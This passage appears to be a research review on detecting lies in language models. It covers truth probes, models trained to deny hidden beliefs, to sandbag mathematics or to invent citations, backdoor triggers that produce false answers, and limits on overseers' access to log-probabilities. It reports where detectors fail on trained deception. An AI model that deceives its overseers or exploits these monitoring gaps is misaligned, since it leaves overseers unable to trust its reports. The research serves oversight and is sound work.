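Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe works. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but only 0.171 when both responses followed the same role-play prompt, so something the tests don't cover must have caused the failure. The new probe could have a similar weakness.

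Other work also supports training probes on examples where truth and instructions conflict. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends fitting probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts. It warns that a below-chance score doesn't by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.07 still separates the two groups well, but with the labels reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth work on the other four, but do poorly on lies that flatter the user and on cases where a prompt makes false statements the expected ones by asking the model to pretend to be dishonest.

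A probe could still respond to how plausible a falsehood sounds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. They also trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people in a historical era believed from falsehoods that they didn't. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, which counts against the simplest form of this concern.

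### Truth signals weaken on unfamiliar text

Likelihood can affect a truth signal even if the signal doesn't measure likelihood. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of true and false statements with typing errors, extra punctuation, translation or Yoda's inverted word order. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a lower score means the model itself separates true from false less clearly.

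For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and the model's own probability that a statement was true each separated true from false among the original simple statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three scores fell as the statements became less likely text, and the score based on the model's own probability fell 40 to 50 percent more steeply than the probe scores. The decline appeared in models from four families, though its size varied greatly.

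Likelihood doesn't explain all of the decline. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the nonlinear probe's score considerably without making the text less likely. Subjects whose original text was likelier, such as US history, weren't more robust either. Haller and colleagues concede that some of their changes are artificial, since few users add random punctuation. Still, an overseer who tests a detector only on ordinary sentences will probably overestimate how well it works on unusual ones.

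### Models prompted to lie and models trained to lie

An overseer would most want to detect lies from a capable model that has developed a hidden goal in training. Nobody has good examples of such models, so researchers train substitutes. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of substitutes and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to represent it as green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex, so a detector that finds no lie could be right. A fair test of a detector needs models whose hidden beliefs researchers can verify.

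Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One acts on the belief that the user is female. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form "je suis allée", but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Other models deliberately do badly at mathematics or invent citations, and deny it.

For comparison, the researchers used prompts to make 31 open models lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. These models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Three of the detectors use log-probabilities or activations:

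- **Unrelated questions:** After the statement, the overseer asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions. A classifier looks for a pattern in the differences between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- **Instruction probe:** A classifier trained on honest and deceptive instructions reads the activations while the model writes its reply.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** A classifier reads the activations where the model answers the question "did you lie?".

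None of them uses the likelihood of the lie itself. These are the median results, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
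| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Detection of prompted lies improved with model capability (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71), but two detectors fell to about chance on trained lies. Part of the drop came from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. The instruction probe still ranked lies above honest statements fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated them.

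Training may not explain the whole drop either. When a prompt alone made a model hide its belief about the user's gender, the instruction probe and the unrelated questions already performed near chance. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that case, so training probably explains its decline.

A fourth detector, a separate language model that read both the reasoning and the reply, reached 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. This favors a detector that reads the reasoning, because it excludes cases where the model kept its belief out of its reasoning.

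They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehavior in general rather than to lying specifically. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95 percent probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Suppose a denial is equally likely to be honest or a lie, and a detector correctly classifies 91 percent of lies and 91 percent of honest statements. A denial it classifies as honest still has a 9 percent chance of being a lie. If the detector's accuracy is 65 percent, that chance is 35 percent.

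Cooney and colleagues' best balanced accuracy with a detector of this kind on GLM 5.1, a large open model, was 0.91, for prompted lies. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach and the weak hope is plausible. Testing the strong hope is also circular. Researchers must first establish what a model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection, so they can only test lies that are detectable in some setting.

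### Belief and commitment

A model's stated confidence can mix up how likely it thinks an answer is to be correct with how firmly it would commit to that answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study in which stated confidence predicted commitment to an answer better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated token log-probabilities tracked correctness. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for two ratings with each answer, one for belief (how likely the answer is to be factually correct) and one for commitment (how firmly the model could defend it).

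When prompted for a false answer, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash had an average belief of only 0.05 to 0.12 in their deceptive answers, while commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Asking for the highest confidence the model could justify raised Qwen's commitment on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed near 0.06. In 78 percent of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, people said they would rather follow the one with higher commitment.

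Low belief also accompanied deception that the models had not been instructed to produce. In scenarios with conflicting incentives, low belief identified Qwen's deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864, compared with 0.732 and 0.723 for low commitment. For GLM, the AUROCs for low belief were 0.716 and 0.825. The paper's headline figure of 0.99 pools results from different prompts, so it may partly reflect differences between them.

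Asad and colleagues also tested average token probability, which is close to the likelihood of the response. It was a weaker signal than reported belief for Qwen and GLM. It did better for GPT-OSS on one benchmark, but that result is based on 33 deceptive responses. The average covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so it doesn't isolate the probability of the false statement.

These results look much better than those for the trained models, partly because nothing had trained these models to conceal their beliefs, whereas Cooney and colleagues trained theirs to deny the truth when asked. The labels may also help, because the judge that identified deception was given the reference answer and normally passed any response that agreed with it, so a score that only tracked correctness would do well. And an AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't fall when a threshold stops working.

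Asad and colleagues' signal also failed on models trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, Gemma and Qwen models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.844 and 0.866. For the Qwen model, belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues suggest that the models behave as though they believe the false answers. If so, the models aren't lying under the usual definition, but an overseer would still miss the falsehoods.

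### Who can see the probabilities

How much overseers can measure depends on their access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers to detect lies that four open models were instructed to tell. Without activations, classifiers trained on 3,000 transcripts reached an average AUROC of 0.90. Adding activations from the layer closest to the output gave 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

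The advantage carried over poorly to other kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind of lie, the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Classifiers detected this kind best using a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and adding activations made them worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the summary contains less information specific to one kind of lie than activations do.

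Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities for any text, including answers the model didn't choose. Companies that host closed models decide which probabilities to reveal. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) obtained token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but not from GPT-5. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report getting the log-probability of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. They also report that requests for several alternative tokens often failed on models after GPT-5.1. The requests that users posted in full had reasoning switched off, and one user quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

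Google's support for log-probabilities has also changed. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probabilities had stopped working for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

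An overseer who sees only the chosen tokens' log-probabilities can calculate the likelihood of the answer a model wrote, but can't compare it with the likelihood of the answer the model avoided. Asking the model to rate its belief requires only text, so it works with any hosted model, but it relies on the model to report its belief honestly.
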